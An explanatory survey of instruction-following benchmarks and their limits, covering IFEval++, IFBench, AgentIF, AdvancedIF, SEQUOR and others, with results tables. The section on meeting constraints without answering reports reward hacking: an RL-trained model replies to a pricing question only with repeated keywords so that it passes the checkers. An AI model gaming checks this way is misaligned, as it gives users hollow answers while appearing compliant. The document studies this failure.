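Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to find out whether a model that passes an IFEval prompt also passes close variants of it. Each of the 541 original prompts has nine variants. Three reword the request, and three add a compatible instruction that the checker ignores. The other three change a value or the task, so "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes all ten prompts. The results are from 2025:

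| Model | Original prompt | Original and one rewording | All ten prompts | Relative fall from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 53.0% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Much of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so GPT-5 was more consistent than that. The middle column is more relevant to someone who sends a request once. Of the original prompts that GPT-5 passed, it failed a rewording about 3% of the time, compared with 18% for Qwen3-0.6B. The ten-prompt score matters more to a developer whose product has to handle every version.

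Adding an instruction reduced compliance more than rewording the prompt did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, but passed the original and all three prompts with an added instruction in 86.5%. The checker doesn't score the added instruction, so this is more evidence that other instructions make a constraint harder to meet.

Dong and colleagues also found that the stricter rule changes the ranking, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th to 7th among 26 open models. But its score was less than two points, or about one standard error, below second place, so its exact rank means little.

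### Constraints that models have practised

A developer can raise a model's IFEval score by training it on the benchmark's 25 constraint types. At least one developer has done so openly. The technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes training data made from IFEval's list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test models on constraints they had not been trained on. Its 300 prompts combine 58 new constraint types with real chatbot requests that were not publicly available. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every $n$th word to be in French.

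They then trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using checking programs to supply the reward. The training covered IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, but none of IFBench's 58:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 87.8% | 53.7% |

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute gaps of this size to overfitting: the models have learned the tested constraints rather than a general skill. But they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The training must also have taught Tülu something general, because its IFBench score rose by 19 points.

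Another of their experiments isolates familiarity better because it changes only the values of the constraints, not their types. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked at least as well as training on those values alone.

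IFBench scores have risen quickly. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page now lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. However, the constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, so training on them may also have contributed to these scores.

A model may also have seen the test prompts themselves during training, which is called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of recent models, but its examples mostly concern coding. On 89 programming tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code lowered Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

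These results don't establish that IFEval or COLLIE prompts have leaked into training data. Memorising prompts would probably also help less on these benchmarks than on coding benchmarks, where a model can memorise a solution, although training data could include old answers that passed. Drawing new target values from recent texts would be an easy way to test for memorisation of COLLIE prompts, but it wouldn't show whether a model had practised the 13 constraint structures.

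### Meeting the constraints without answering the request

Training on checkable constraints can make answers worse. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and wants the answer to have at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model's answer consists only of the highlighted keywords, repeated, with no attempt at the calculation.

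Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward for answering the request well, which brought the score back up to 31.6. But the added reward also reduced the IFBench score to about 30%, erasing most of the gain on that benchmark.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes the same pattern of high compliance and low answer quality in other models trained this way. It also notes that several developers report only IFBench's compliance score, a score that would not reveal the problem.

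The gains may not carry over to more natural tasks either. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks models to draft documents from an outline, with constraints attached to particular sections. Training on the 29 practice constraints released with IFBench barely improved performance on these tasks and lowered scores on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of requests written by experts. Training on drafting tasks, where most of the reward depends on required content, did not lower AdvancedIF scores.

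### Instructions from real applications

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) of 50 real AI agents, including the coding assistant Cursor. GPT-4o drafted the user requests and people rewrote them, so only the system prompts come from real use. The 707 combined prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, whereas an IFEval prompt averages fewer than 50 words.

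The best model fully followed 27.2% of AgentIF's instructions. GPT-4o, which scored 87.0% on IFEval, met 58.5% of AgentIF's individual constraints. It did much worse on constraints that apply only under some condition (35.1%) and on those about using tools correctly (43.2%). COLLIE-v1 and ManyIFEval include neither type. All the models in the study are now out of date, so 27.2% doesn't show how well current models would do.

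A comparison with ManyIFEval's ten-constraint prompts gives a surprising result:

| GPT-4o's results | Per-constraint pass rate | Full pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ManyIFEval, ten constraints | 85% | 21% |
| AgentIF, 11.9 constraints on average | 58.5% | 26.4% |

GPT-4o met a much smaller share of the constraints in AgentIF than in ManyIFEval, but fully passed a slightly larger share of the prompts. Its misses in AgentIF must have been heavily concentrated in certain prompts. The number of constraints also varies between prompts, and Qi and colleagues leave out conditional constraints whose condition doesn't apply, so some prompts may have had only a few constraints to meet. The similar full pass rates are probably a coincidence, and a developer could not have used ManyIFEval's results to predict which AgentIF constraints GPT-4o would miss.

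For AdvancedIF, experts wrote the requests and the yes-or-no criteria for 1,645 conversations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedIF*, report full pass rates for three types of conversation:

| Model | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 81.3% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
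| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |

Reducing GPT-5's reasoning lowered its average score by only 2.4 points and hardly changed its score on system prompts. A test like COLLIE, where reasoning models have a large lead, could therefore exaggerate the value of reasoning for some real instructions.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models satisfy ordinary users, because the experts kept only requests that a model had already failed, which makes the set harder than normal use. The judge, o3-mini, also makes mistakes. It scored 0.706 against expert labels on a strict version of macro-F1, which counts its grading of a response as correct only if it judges every criterion correctly.

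He and colleagues also show how much IFEval can miss. When they trained Llama 4 Maverick with rewards based on criteria like AdvancedIF's, its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but its IFEval score only went from 89.9% to 90.0%. Some improvement on AdvancedIF is unsurprising, since the training resembled it.

### Longer conversations

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, test whether models keep following instructions through conversations of 50 turns. They extracted constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and filtered out those that were too subjective or that models would follow anyway, among others, which left 1,446. Accuracy is the share of answers at a given turn that meet every constraint then in force:

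| How the user gives the constraints | Average fall from first to last turn, 11 models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | over 11% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two more later | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of conversation length, because the model has one constraint at the first turn and three at the last. Conversations with three constraints throughout are a fairer comparison. Once all three constraints were in place, accuracy was lower in the conversations that had added them one by one than in those that had all three from the start, so adding constraints gradually seems to make them somewhat harder to follow.

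When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level, then fell again. This suggests that distance from the instruction matters more than the length of the conversation. Some models also couldn't fit the whole conversation in their input, so the earliest messages were dropped. This could explain part of the decline but not all of it, because average accuracy also fell by 27% in conversations where constraints changed at random times and the active ones were always recent enough to fit.

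The judge also makes errors. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on answers that other models had written either to follow a constraint or to break it. It rejected 11.5% of the answers written to follow the constraint and accepted 0.7% of the others. If such errors were independent, it would reject 31% of answers that met three constraints. Reported accuracy is therefore probably too low, especially with three constraints. But the judge grades each turn separately, so a constant error rate can't produce a decline over the conversation. The 11.5% may be too high, because people checked only some of the test answers.

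In ComplexIF's conversations, by contrast, the pass rate shows no decline between four and ten user messages. Xu and colleagues found that it rose by 0.53 points per message, with a standard error of 0.46. Over six extra messages, that is compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 9-point rise.

The two results don't conflict. If SEQUOR's 26% fall for one constraint were spread evenly over the conversation, accuracy would fall by about 3% of its starting value over six turns. A 3% fall from ComplexIF's average pass rate of 25% would be less than one percentage point, too small for the study to detect. SEQUOR's models also continue from their own earlier answers, including any mistakes, while ComplexIF's don't.

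### Are letter counts and word positions too artificial?

A model could fail some of these tests and still be very useful, because they use constraints that few people need, such as making the seventh word of a sentence "beach". Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their own constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived". One of them requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, which would make most summaries worse.

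The main defence of artificial constraints is that they isolate a model's control over its text, and a program can check them exactly. If a prompt asks for a sentence on any subject with a given seventh word, and the model gets that word wrong, the cause is fairly clear. When a support bot breaks one of its standing instructions, the cause could be the model, ambiguous wording or a mistake by the judge. Kutomanov adds that natural constraints vary in difficulty and affect one another, so counting them doesn't measure how much a model can handle. Some practical requirements also resemble artificial ones, such as a 280-character limit for a social media post.

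This is a good reason to use artificial tests to diagnose failures, but not to predict performance in use. A model may follow constraints less reliably when it also has to solve a problem. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal (2026) that combined IFEval's format constraints with increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for constraints on the end of the answer. The constraints could also make models worse at the task. One model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27%.

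Artificial tests can also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. In ComplexIF, models met 90.6% of criteria such as keeping a persona, but only 37.5% of the program-checked constraints. A model that scores low on the second group may still do most of what a user asks. Scores on artificial constraints can overstate or understate compliance with real instructions, so there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

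### Do the benchmarks agree on which model is best?

A benchmark could still be useful if it ranked models by how well they follow real instructions. Xu and colleagues ranked seven open models on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks and on IFBench, and found a correlation of 0.82 between the two rankings. But ComplexIF takes its program-checked constraints from IFBench, so the two tests are not independent. The correlation is also very imprecise because it comes from only seven models, with a rough 95% interval from below 0.2 to above 0.95.

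The correlation between scores on ComplexIF's program-checked and rubric tasks is more informative, because the two sets use different constraints. It was 0.92 across 14 models, but much of this agreement comes from separating strong models from weak ones. The same seven models make up the top half of both rankings, and within that group the correlation is only 0.43. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is sixth on the program-checked tasks and third on the rubric tasks.

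Goldstein and colleagues found a larger disagreement when they changed where the constraints apply. The scores below are weighted averages over constraints, with 1 as the maximum:

| Model | Constraints on separate sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano score about the same when the constraints apply to the whole document, as they do in IFEval, but their scores differ widely when each section has its own constraints. A developer who needs reports with different rules for each section would learn little about these two models from the whole-document test.

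In OpenAI's comparison, models also ranked differently on COLLIE than on the company's own developer instructions. These benchmarks can help rule out weak models, but they are much less reliable for choosing between strong ones. A developer making that choice would do better to test both models on a few hundred prompts from the intended application, with the system prompt and conversation length real users will encounter.
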